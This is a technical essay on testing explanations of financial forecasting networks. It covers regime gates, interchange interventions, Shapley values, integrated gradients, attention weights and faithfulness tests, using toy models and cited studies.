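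On 1,026 NASDAQ stocks, the stock branch alone had an information coefficient of 0.0334, here the daily Pearson correlation between forecasts and returns. The combinations did better:

| Weights on the two branches | IC | Yearly excess return after costs | Information ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0421 | 7.5% | 1.34 | 5.8% |
| Fixed, tuned on earlier data | 0.0426 | 7.3% | 1.29 | 6.2% |
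| Regime gate | 0.0443 | 8.4% | 1.12 | 9.6% |

Most of the improvement over the stock branch comes from averaging the branches. Equal weights gain 0.0087, and the gate adds another 0.0022 (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0037). When Wang and colleagues shuffled the dates of the regime inputs, the total gain fell from 0.0109 to 0.0084, slightly below the gain from equal weights. The gate's extra accuracy therefore depended on having the correct regime information for each day. This is better evidence of a working regime mechanism than Ye's removal test.

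A regime mechanism can be real and improve forecasts without improving the portfolio. Equal weights produced a higher information ratio (a portfolio's excess return over its benchmark, divided by the volatility of that excess return) than the gate did. On S&P 500 stocks, the two methods earned almost the same excess return, but equal weights again had the higher ratio, 1.35 against 0.99. The gate also traded more.

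Labeling this gate's states "calm" and "turbulent" would also be misleading, because volatility is its less important input. Without the volatility input, the gate kept most of its gain over the stock branch (0.0099), but without the factor measures it was hardly better than equal weights (0.0089). The gate blends the branches rather than switching between them. Its average entropy, which measures how evenly it splits the weight, was 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. A constant split of about one third and two thirds would give the same value.

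Shuffling individual days makes coincidences look less likely than they are, because regimes persist and the shuffle destroys that persistence along with the timing. Suppose a test covers 200 days, and the label is "calm" for 100 consecutive days and "crisis" for the rest. One expert happens to do better for 100 consecutive days and another does better for the rest, and the label picks the better expert on 180 days. After a shuffle of individual days, the label would pick correctly on about 100 days, give or take 7, so 180 looks impossible by chance. But if the tester instead slides the whole series of labels along the calendar, moving the days that fall off the end back to the beginning, 21 of the 200 possible positions do at least as well as 180. Two unrelated slow-moving series would therefore match that well about one time in ten.

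To fix this, researchers can slide the labels in this way, or shuffle long blocks of days, and compare the real result with all the rearranged ones. Wang and colleagues used a single permutation, chosen in advance, and do not say whether it preserved persistence. Their NASDAQ test lasted 237 trading days, and two of the gate's three inputs are 60-day averages, so the test contains only about four non-overlapping readings of each. The data end in 2017, an unusually quiet year for US shares, and cannot show how the gate would behave in a crash.

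### Swapping in the regime of another day

Shuffling shows whether regime information matters on average, but not whether the forecast changes in the way the label implies. To test this, one can take the regime state from one day, insert it into the network's calculation for another day, and compare the result with a prediction made from the label. In research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, this is called an interchange intervention. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines it as fixing a variable at the value it would have taken with a different input. The algorithm is a good description if it and the network respond alike to such changes, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls having the same counterfactual behaviour.

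For a network with a gate, the procedure is short:

1. Run the network on a calm day and record each expert's output.
2. Run it on a crisis day and record the gate's weights.
3. Combine the calm day's expert outputs using the crisis day's weights.
4. Compare the new forecast with the one that the label predicts.

The tester should write down the prediction before step 3. The tester should also swap weights between days with the same label, where the prediction is little change.

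In the toy model, the state to swap is v. Suppose the label predicts only the direction of the forecast, which for a rising asset should be positive in a calm state and negative in a crisis state. If the inserted values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prediction is right in five swaps out of six. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that researchers usually summarise such tests in a single score, interchange intervention accuracy, which here would be 83%. It recommends splitting the inputs into groups within which swaps work and groups within which they don't. This is useful in the toy model because the prediction always fails when v is between 0.5 and 2/3 and always holds outside that range. A risk manager can use the range to decide when to distrust the label, but can't do that with the 83% score alone.

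In a real network such as Ye's, unlike in the toy model, a tester has to choose between swapping only the two regime variables and swapping all of the gate's weights. Swapping only the variables can produce an impossible day, with the market in a crash while the stock's own recent volatility is low. Swapping the weights avoids this, but it also carries over any other information the gate took from the stock's features. Choosing pairs of days on which the stock itself looked similar reduces both problems. Neither Ye nor Wang and colleagues report such a swap, so their studies don't show whether the forecasts would move as a regime name implies.

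### Can any story be aligned with any network?

A gate is a visible part of the network, but many networks have none. A developer who says that such a network "represents" the regime has to find the regime in its hidden layers, which hold the intermediate numbers between inputs and forecast. Information is normally spread over many of these numbers, so the developer fits an alignment map, a function that converts them into new variables, one of which is supposed to represent the regime. The swap then takes place on that variable.

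Such maps can reveal real structure. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects share the same relation, for instance whether both pairs match. Researchers could not find the intermediate steps, such as "the first pair matches", in separate groups of neurons, but found them after a simple rotation of the hidden layer.

A more flexible map can find an algorithm that the network hasn't learned. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. On a task that involves identifying who receives something in a sentence, their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, so the accuracy came from the maps. By the same reasoning, a developer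 with a flexible enough map could appear to show that an untrained network "switches to a defensive strategy in a crisis".

One reply is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of admissible maps as part of any claim that a system implements an algorithm, and they argue for choosing maps by how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. Many researchers allow only linear maps such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues accept that this blocks their result, but point out that it assumes networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. They also found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler during training. This suggests fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network as a control, because the test has no value if the untrained copy also passes.

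Linear maps are not safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network and produce what looks like a causal variable. A network with two hidden numbers is enough to see how. Let c be 1 on calm days and −1 on crisis days, let d be any other number, and let the forecast simply be d. The network stores the regime but never uses it. Now define two new variables:

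a = d + c

b = d − c

The forecast is then (a + b)/2. If d = 0.5 on both a calm day and a crisis day, a is 1.5 and b is −0.5 on the calm day, while a is −0.5 and b is 1.5 on the crisis day. If a tester labels a "the regime" and inserts its crisis value into the calm day, both variables equal −0.5 and the forecast falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The network then appears to lower its forecast in a crisis, although changing c alone would not affect the forecast.

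Sutter and colleagues found such features in real language models. In one experiment, they located a variable that seemed to be the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, and swapping it changed the model's answers accordingly. But deleting the two dimensions that the map had used only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random dimensions left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed the variable to add, even though the variable could control the answer. Sutter and colleagues caution that it isn't proof, because networks can compensate for deleted parts.

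Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. *Parasite Features* recounts an earlier exchange in which Makelov and colleagues called a similar effect an illusion because it used directions that normally have no influence on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not in itself a fault. *Parasite Features* makes the narrower objection that joining the two parts misdescribes the network, because they have no causal connection in its normal operation. In the example above, the visible symptom is that c equals 0 after the swap, which does not happen on either calm or crisis days.

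*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three safeguards that it says reduce the problem but do not eliminate it: requiring each variable to use a separate part of the system, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is in the network.

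Models with an explicit gate are easier to test, because a tester can swap the gate's weights without fitting a map. For a regime found in a hidden layer, a developer should use a simple map, fit it on one period and test it unchanged on a later one. It is also worth deleting the supposed regime variable to see whether the forecasts get worse. A high swap score alone is weak evidence that the regime explains the forecast.

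### When the label is right and the model has stopped working

A label can pass all of these tests without showing that the model has become unreliable. Suppose the toy model was accurate for years, and then assets start to follow their trends in turbulent markets too. Trend and volatility look the same as before. On a day with m = 1 and v = 0.9, the label "crisis" is correct and explains the forecast of −0.7, but the forecast is now wrong. The label doesn't reflect the change because it depends only on the inputs, and the change was in how returns relate to them.

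Sanderink (2026) gives a mathematical version of this point in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*. The paper considers detectors that combine a model's error estimates for individual stocks, where each estimate depends only on the inputs. For telling two equally likely regimes apart, the best possible balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates in the two regimes) is at most

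½ × (1 + δ)

where δ measures how much the distribution of the inputs differs between the regimes, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.1, no detector of this kind can exceed 55%. If only the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, δ is 0 and the detector can do no better than a coin toss. The same logic applies to a regime label calculated from those inputs.

Sanderink tested the idea on a model that ranked up to 100 AI-related US stocks between 2016 and early 2025. The model consists of decision trees, so the results may not carry over exactly to neural networks. The mean correlation between its 90-day rankings and returns was about −0.07 in 2021 and about zero in 2024. Investors rotated between themes in both years. Sanderink reports that volatility did not indicate these failures.

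A second model estimated how wrong each stock's ranking was likely to be. It did this fairly well for individual stocks, with a rank correlation of 0.19 between estimated and actual errors. But when averaged over all stocks, the estimates hardly distinguished days when the ranking worked from days when it failed. Their AUROC, the probability of ordering a randomly chosen good day and bad day correctly, was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the state probabilities of a hidden Markov model to the error model changed its rank correlation by less than 0.001. The error model's inputs already included market volatility and the VIX, so the state probabilities were again redundant.

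A rule based on the VIX scored 0.449, with a confidence interval that included chance, and raised false alarms in three periods of high volatility when the strategy made money. An index built mainly from the model's own recent accuracy scored 0.721, but the target in that test was the accuracy of forecasts whose 20-day outcomes had just become known. Accuracy changes slowly from day to day, so an average of recent accuracy will match that target almost automatically. Sanderink therefore calls the score a measurement of persistence. The index scored 0.523 against the outcomes of forecasts made the same day, which are what an investor would want to know.

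Trading on the index also lowered risk-adjusted returns. Sanderink's recommended strategy, which stops trading when the index is low and also limits risky positions, stayed out of the market on 47% of days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.88, against 2.73 for the same rankings without these controls, and its largest loss in the crisis periods fell only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

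## How feature shares are calculated

Developers usually calculate a share such as "momentum 45%" by converting an attribution to a percentage. Four kinds of attribution are common, and they measure different things.

| Source of the share | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | How much does the feature move one forecast away from a reference forecast, averaged over all orders of adding the features? |
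| Integrated gradients | How much of that movement comes through the feature if all features change together, in a straight line? |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose over a whole data set if someone scrambles the feature? |
| Weights inside the network | How heavily does the network weight the feature at one point in its calculation? |

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Let g(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the attribution of feature i is

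φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ g(S with i) − g(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

A network needs a number for every input, so no feature can really be absent. The simplest solution is to set absent features to their values in a baseline. For the toy model m(2 − 3v) at m = 1 and v = 0.5, with a baseline of m = 0 and v = 0, there are four outputs to calculate:

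- neither feature present: 0
- trend only (m = 1, v = 0): 2
- volatility only (m = 0, v = 0.5): 0
- both present: 0.5

If trend comes first, it adds 2, and volatility then subtracts 1.5. If volatility comes first, it adds nothing, and trend then adds 0.5. The average contribution is 1.25 for trend and −0.75 for volatility. These add up to 0.5, the forecast minus the forecast at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

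Exact Shapley values require an output for every set of features, so a model with 18 features needs 262,144 outputs. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP methods therefore sample some of the sets or use the model's structure. The results are usually approximate for neural networks, though they can be exact for decision trees.

### Integrated gradients

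A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients start at the baseline b, move all the features in a straight line to their actual values x, and add up each feature's part of the change along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The whole path matters because the gradient at its end can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only about 0.034 at x = 1. Someone who looked only at that final gradient would conclude that x hardly matters.

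Integrated gradients also satisfy completeness. In the toy model they give the same 1.25 and −0.75 as Shapley values, because the model's most complicated operation is multiplying trend by volatility. The methods differ for a forecast of m²v. With m = v = 1 and a baseline of zero, Shapley values give each feature half, while integrated gradients give trend two thirds.

### Permutation importance

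Permutation importance requires a data set with known outcomes. The tester shuffles one feature's values among the rows, runs the model again and compares the errors:

importance of j = error with feature j shuffled − original error

Suppose the toy model's forecasts are always exactly right, m is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and v takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, independently of m. Shuffling trend raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling volatility raises it from 0 to 1.5. The shares are therefore 57% and 43%. They are the same for every forecast because they are calculated over the whole data set.

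If the outcomes are pure noise, shuffling either feature leaves the expected error unchanged, so both importances are about zero even though the formula still uses both features. A low permutation importance can therefore mean either that the model ignores a feature or that it uses the feature without gaining accuracy. This ambiguity matters for return forecasts, where signals are weak.

### Weights inside the network

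Some networks calculate weights that already look like shares. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Lim and colleagues designed to forecast several time steps ahead, has variable selection weights. Barik and Paul (2025), in *Quantum Temporal Fusion Transformer*, restate its formulas, which in simplified notation are

w = softmax(N(z))

output of this stage = Σⱼ wⱼ × hⱼ

Here z contains the encoded values of all the variables at one time step, N is a small sub-network that turns them into one score per variable, and hⱼ is the processed version of variable j. Softmax converts scores aⱼ into positive weights that add up to one: wⱼ = e^(aⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(aᵢ). The network also has attention weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K are matrices that the network computes from its inputs and d is their width. These weights apply to days rather than variables, so they cannot give a share for momentum.

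A selection weight describes one intermediate stage, and later layers may discard much of its output. Suppose volatility has the processed values (0, 1) and a weight of 90%, while trend has (1, 0) and a weight of 10%. The weighted sum is (0.1, 0.9). If the later layers use only the first number, the 0.9 from volatility never reaches the forecast. The weights also have no sign, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the forecast.

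In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) compared these weights with the true importance of each variable in artificial data. They generated a series that resembled electricity demand and calculated the true importances from the generating formula. The Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast the series as accurately as the best model in the comparison. However, neither its weights for past inputs nor its weights for future inputs matched the true importances, and no linear combination of the two sets did either. The network also gave weight to two variables that were pure noise.

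The mismatch shows that the weights are a poor guide to what drives the series. It does not prove that they misdescribe the network, because the true importances describe the data, and a network can forecast accurately in more than one way. Two standard SHAP approximations, applied to a different network with the same accuracy, also deviated from the true importances for several key variables.

### From an attribution to a percentage

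Attributions can be negative, so developers usually take absolute values before calculating shares:

shareᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ |φⱼ|

In the toy model, dividing the absolute contributions by their sum turns 1.25 for trend and −0.75 for volatility into shares of 62.5% and 37.5%. These shares don't show that the two features moved the forecast in opposite directions. Dividing the signed contributions by the forecast keeps the signs but gives shares of 250% and −150%, which few readers would find helpful.

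The shares also do not show the size of the forecast, so an investor who sees only the shares cannot tell a strong recommendation from no recommendation. At m = 10 and v = 0.5, the forecast is ten times as large, but the shares are the same. At m = 1 and v = 2/3, the forecast is zero because trend contributes 1 and volatility contributes −1, but a report would still show 50% for each.

Information about interactions is lost even earlier, when the attributions are calculated. The toy forecast is the sum of 2m, which depends on trend alone, and −3mv, which depends on both features. Shapley values split the second term equally between the features. The model 1.25m − 1.5v has no interaction, but at m = 1 and v = 0.5 it gives the same forecast, attributions and shares as the toy model. If the trend reverses to m = −1 and v stays at 0.5, the toy model forecasts −0.5 and the other model forecasts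 −2.

### How the baseline changes the shares

The exact Shapley values for the same toy forecast depend heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Trend | Volatility | Share of trend | Share of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, v = 0 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| m = 0, v = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| m = 0, v = 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 75% |

The model, the inputs and the forecast of 0.5 are the same in every row. The first row compares today with a trendless, perfectly calm market, and volatility lowers the forecast because today is less calm. In the second row, the baseline has the same volatility as today, so volatility explains none of the difference. The third row compares today with a market at maximum volatility, so today's lower volatility raises the forecast. With a baseline volatility of 5/6, trend's share would be 0% and volatility's would be 100%.

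None of these results is a mistake, because the right baseline depends on the question. A risk manager should use a normal day to explain why today's forecast differs from a normal day's, or a crisis to see how today compares with one. Software often uses zero, the mean of the data, or an average over many past examples. If the developer has standardised the features, zero is each feature's average. If not, zero may mean a market without any volatility, which has never existed.

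Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence becomes a fault when researchers fail to state the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. Their taxonomy covers additive attribution methods, which split one prediction into a sum of contributions, and it classifies them by five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference the method compares the input with
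- which path it follows between the two
- which changed inputs it tries
- what quantity it passes back through the network's layers

Shapley values depend mainly on the first choice, and integrated gradients on the second and third. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

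### Correlated features

When features are correlated, it also matters how the method fills in the absent ones. Independent fill-in draws their values from past data without regard to the features that are present. Conditional fill-in uses only values that occur together with the present features:

independent: g(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: g(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here x_S are today's values of the present features, X is a random past example, and X_rest is the part of X that replaces the values of the absent features.

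Suppose a model is given two momentum measures, a and b, which are always equal in the data and average zero. Its forecast equals a, and today both measures equal 1. With independent fill-in, a gets an attribution of 1 and b gets 0. With conditional fill-in, each gets 0.5 because knowing either measure reveals the other, even though the model never uses b.

Independent fill-in has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on impossible inputs such as a = 1 and b = 0. For example, the formula a + 10(a − b) makes the same forecasts as before on all real data, because a − b is always zero. For a forecast of 1, independent fill-in now gives 11 to a and −10 to b, while conditional fill-in still gives 0.5 to each.

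Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent fill-in for almost all uses because conditional fill-in treats association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional fill-in for risk management because independent fill-in tests the model on implausible inputs. Independent fill-in is better for checking whether a model uses b, and conditional fill-in is better for finding out what b reveals about the forecast. However, conditional fill-in requires an estimate of how all the features vary together, and that estimate may be wrong.

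Retraining can also change the shares of near-duplicate measures. Another training run might produce a model whose forecast equals b instead of a. The forecasts would be identical, but with independent fill-in, a's share would fall from 100% to 0% and b's would rise from 0% to 100%. If the two measures were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, conditional fill-in would give 55% to whichever measure the model uses and 45% to the other. Their order would still reverse, but each share would change by only ten percentage points.

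Grouping the two measures as "momentum" solves this problem, because the group gets all the credit in both versions. The developer has to add the signed attributions before calculating percentages. Suppose the model with attributions of 11 and −10 also has a volume feature with an attribution of 1. Adding up the individual shares gives momentum 95%. Adding the attributions first gives momentum and volume an attribution of 1 each, so each has a 50% share.

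A developer can also treat the group as a single player from the start, as Hertel and colleagues did with each past day's demand figures. This made one SHAP method about 140 times faster. The group's share can differ from the sum of its features' individual Shapley values. For example, if a model multiplies three features that all equal 1, and the baseline is zero, two of the features together get 2/3 when their separate values are added but 1/2 when they count as one player. The group's share still depends on the baseline, and it cannot show which feature within the group the model relies on.

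### What the impossibility results prove

Investors cannot safely use an attribution to predict what happens if a feature changes. In the toy model, with maximum volatility as the baseline, volatility has an attribution of +0.75 and trend has −0.25, yet raising volatility lowers the forecast and strengthening the trend raises it. With a baseline volatility of 0.5, volatility has an attribution of zero, although raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the forecast from 0.5 to 0.2.

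Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the current input, such as rising or falling. For any test based only on the attribution,

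specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of behaviour. Guessing at random achieves equality, so no such test can guarantee anything better.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline puts some probability on values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any of the local behaviours in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The proof works because the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour far from the current input, so one can adjust that behaviour to construct two models with the same attribution but opposite responses near the input.

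This is a worst-case result, so some attributions of trained networks may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data. The researchers recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs to test a feature's effect directly.

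Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe this theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is incorrect, since SHAP has both properties. Their own theorem is about rankings of features by overall importance. It proves that, under one condition, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do
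- stable: it is the same for every retrained version of the model
- complete: it puts every pair of features in some order

The condition is that for any two features in a correlated group, some version of the model ranks the first higher and another version ranks the second higher. A stable and complete ranking must then contradict one of these versions, because it puts the two features in the same order for both. The condition fails if training always produces the same model or if the algorithm favours particular features.

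In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on the same kind of data, with five correlated income features. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which model produced the explanation. But correlation alone is not enough to make rankings unstable. In 32,581 real loans from the US platform Lending Club, the researchers found three correlated pairs of features but no unstable rankings, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

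Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The average describes which features models of this kind tend to use. But a lender makes its decisions with one model, and the average may not be faithful to that model. The theorem concerns only the order of features, so a reversal from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55% counts as much as one from 100% and 0% to 0% and 100%. A developer can avoid much of the problem by reporting the shares of feature groups and how much those shares vary between training runs.

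### From the model's output to the Sharpe ratio

Even an accurate attribution of a forecast does not show which features earn money. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* extends attribution from a model's output to the portfolio's results. The study used 18 features of 346 large US stocks to trade daily from 2006 to 2024, once with a neural network and once with decision trees. Both models produce portfolio positions directly, without a separate return forecast.

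The method multiplies each feature i by an exposure λᵢ, which is normally 1, and asks how a small change in λᵢ would affect a result Q:

φᵢ(Q) = ∂Q/∂λᵢ, at λ = 1

Q can be a portfolio weight, turnover, return, volatility or the Sharpe ratio. Because each of these depends on the one before, the chain rule carries the attribution from step to step. For the return after costs on day t, it is

φᵢ(net return) = Σₙ φᵢ(wₙ) × Rₙ − c × φᵢ(turnover)

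where wₙ is the weight of stock n, Rₙ is its return above the risk-free rate, and c is the trading cost per unit of turnover. If μ is the mean daily net return and σ its volatility, the attribution of the annual Sharpe ratio is

φᵢ(Sharpe) = √252 × [ φᵢ(μ) × σ − μ × φᵢ(σ) ] / σ²

A feature can therefore raise the Sharpe ratio by increasing the mean return or reducing volatility, and it can lower the ratio by causing too much trading.

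In the neural network, 13 of the 18 features contributed positively to the Sharpe ratio before trading costs, but only 6 did after costs of 0.05% of the amount traded. Two features based on short-term returns, the latest unexplained return and the predicted next one, had small effects on the model's positions but large effects on turnover. They helped performance before costs but were the most harmful features after costs. The network turned over 26.7% of its portfolio on an average day, and the resulting costs reduced its mean annual return from 6.0% to 2.7%.

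The first step of the chain is approximate because the study uses SHAP values of the model's output in place of the derivatives. The two can differ considerably when features interact. In the toy model, the derivatives are 0.5 for trend and −1.5 for volatility, while the Shapley values with a zero baseline are 1.25 and −0.75. To check the approximation, the researchers estimated Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio itself. Their correlation with the chain-rule attributions was about 0.90 for the network and 0.76 for the trees, so the approximation seems to work reasonably well for these models.

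The attributions for individual years are much less certain. Only 9.6% of the network's yearly attributions of the net Sharpe ratio were statistically significant at the 5% level, and about 5% would be significant by chance if no feature had any effect. However, the attributions contained useful information when accumulated over time. The researchers used attributions from earlier periods to raise or lower each feature's exposure, without retraining the network. Its net Sharpe ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly because average daily turnover fell to 13.0%.

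## Testing whether feature shares describe the model

An attribution method produces a share such as "momentum 45%" whether or not the share describes the model. A tester can check this by changing the inputs, the network, the training data, the random seed or the method itself, and seeing whether the shares and forecasts respond as they should. Each of these tests can pass a wrong share, and some can reject a correct one.

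### Why adding up to the forecast proves nothing

If a method is built to make feature contributions sum exactly to the model's forecast, that sum is no evidence of faithfulness, though developers sometimes point to it. Sarpong and Commey write that methods that satisfy completeness "pass trivially" when evaluators score them on it. A worthless method could also pass by giving trend a random number and volatility the rest of the forecast.

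*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) uses a far more sensible method, but the fact that its shares add up exactly to the forecast is no better evidence that they describe the model. The method starts from neutral inputs, reveals groups of real inputs in a fixed order, and credits each group with the change in the forecast when it is revealed. In the toy model at m = 1 and v = 0.5, volatility gets −1.5 if trend is revealed first and 0 if volatility is revealed first. The shares add up to the forecast of 0.5 in both orders, but volatility contributes to it in only one.

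An exact sum can also come from the network's own structure. *AnchorMoE* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that classifies a time series by adding up one term for each segment of time. These terms are part of the network's actual computation, which is an advantage over a post-hoc explanation. But the network compares every segment with the average of all segments before it calculates the terms. Changing one segment can therefore change the terms of the others, so a segment's term does not show what would happen if that segment were different.

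It is still worth checking the sum, because a mismatch can reveal a coding error or a poor approximation.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test checks whether the features with the largest attributions actually move the forecast:

1. Rank the features by the size of their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, run the model again and record how far the forecast moves.
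3. Continue down the ranking until every feature has a neutral value.
4. Repeat with the features in random order and compare the results.

An insertion test starts from neutral inputs, restores the real values in ranked order, and measures how quickly the original forecast returns. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should move sooner than it does when the values are restored in random order.

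The toy model shows that a correct attribution can fail both tests. With a baseline of zero, the model's exact Shapley values give trend the larger share.

| Feature | Share | Change in forecast if deleted first | Distance from forecast if restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 62.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Volatility | 37.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting volatility raises the forecast from 0.5 to 2, while deleting trend only lowers it to 0. By both tests, volatility should therefore rank first. The Shapley values are still correct, because they average over all orders of adding the features, whereas a deletion test starts with every feature present. A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the attribution contains a calculation error.

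The result also depends on the neutral value, which can create inputs that never occur in a market. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) specifies its deletion test with three replacement values, which makes it possible to check whether the result depends on that choice. Redundant features, such as the two income measures in the earlier loan example, cause a different problem, because deleting only one of them changes nothing.

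Random order is a fairly easy standard to beat. Replacing an extreme value with an average one tends to change a forecast a lot, so ranking inputs by how unusual they are today might beat random order without using any information about the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of networks that model the Earth system, therefore also compares its attributions with a ranking by input size. For a similar comparison, someone testing a trading model could rank features by how far they are from their normal values.

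An even easier test to pass is whether removing the features ranked most important changes the output more than removing those ranked least important. *Shapley in Context* (2026) runs this test on risk factors that a language-based model uses for Silicon Valley Bank, Wells Fargo and the shoe company Crocs. Removing the most important factors changed the output much more. That is useful evidence, but a ranking can pass with the important factors in the wrong order, as long as it separates them from the unimportant ones.

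### Passing on average and failing on one trade

Kechyn's sales study is the closest recent evidence from forecasting outside finance. Its network was trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, each for one product in one store, and uses 90 days of sales and promotions to forecast the next 16 days. For each of 30 randomly chosen series, Kechyn ran deletion and insertion tests and measured the gap between the results for ranked order and random order. A positive gap means the ranking did better than random order.

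| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation across series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The averages are clearly better than chance, and they stayed similar when Kechyn repeated the tests with five different random samples of reference data. But the gaps vary greatly between series, and Kechyn acknowledges that "individual series can depart substantially from the average". If the gaps were normally distributed, the ranking would do worse than random order on about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test.

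An investor who asks why a model bought a particular share needs an explanation that is right for that forecast, so the method's average score is not enough. A tester can run the deletion test on that forecast, compare the ranking with 1,000 random orders, and report how many of the random orders did better. This usually takes little computing time for a model with a few dozen features.

Kechyn's tests appear to rank single input positions, such as one day's sales, by their SHAP values. The contributions that sum exactly to the forecast are for groups of inputs and come from a separate method that reveals the groups in order. The good average results therefore support the SHAP ranking more directly than they support the group contributions.

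### The dispute over attention

Attention weights resemble feature shares because they are positive, add up to one and come from the network itself. Researchers have long disagreed about whether they explain the network's output. Sceptics showed that very different weights can often lead to almost the same prediction. For example, if a network encodes both volatility and trading volume as 0.8, their weighted average is 0.8 whether the weights are 90% and 10% or 10% and 90%. Such cases are more likely when features move together, as they often do in markets.

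Defenders replied that finding alternative weights does not make the learned ones meaningless, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Xie and colleagues still call attention-based attribution contested, arguing that the weights reflect how information travels through the network rather than how much each feature affects the result.

One approach is to test the attention weights of a particular network. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) did this in *CVTA* for a network that forecasts the measurements of intensive-care patients from 37 variables. They masked the three variables with the highest weights, rescaled the remaining weights and measured the change in mean squared error. The error rose by 0.0417, whereas masking the three variables with the lowest weights lowered it by only about 0.00001.

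The network clearly relies on the variables that get the most attention. The comparison with the bottom three is weaker evidence than it seems, because masking a weight that is already close to zero has almost no effect in any network. Three randomly chosen variables would be a better control. The weights are also not shares of the forecast, because the network adds the output of two attention branches to the last observed value of the variable it is forecasting. Attention therefore accounts only for the predicted change from that value.

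### Retraining and randomizing the network

In a retraining test, the tester removes the top-ranked features from the training data, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy falls. The tester then compares this drop with the drop when the same number of randomly chosen features are removed. Because each new network is trained without the removed features, the test avoids the unusual inputs that deleting features can create for a network already trained on them.

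However, the new network can learn substitutes for the missing features, a problem that also limited Ye's removal test. Retraining tests therefore show which information is hard to replace, not which features the original network uses. They are also slow, because the tester has to train several networks for each set of features to average out the effect of random seeds.

A randomization test replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers and recalculates the attributions. If momentum still has a 45% share, that figure cannot reflect anything the network learned. The test detects methods whose results depend mainly on the inputs, such as those that give a large share to any feature with a large value.

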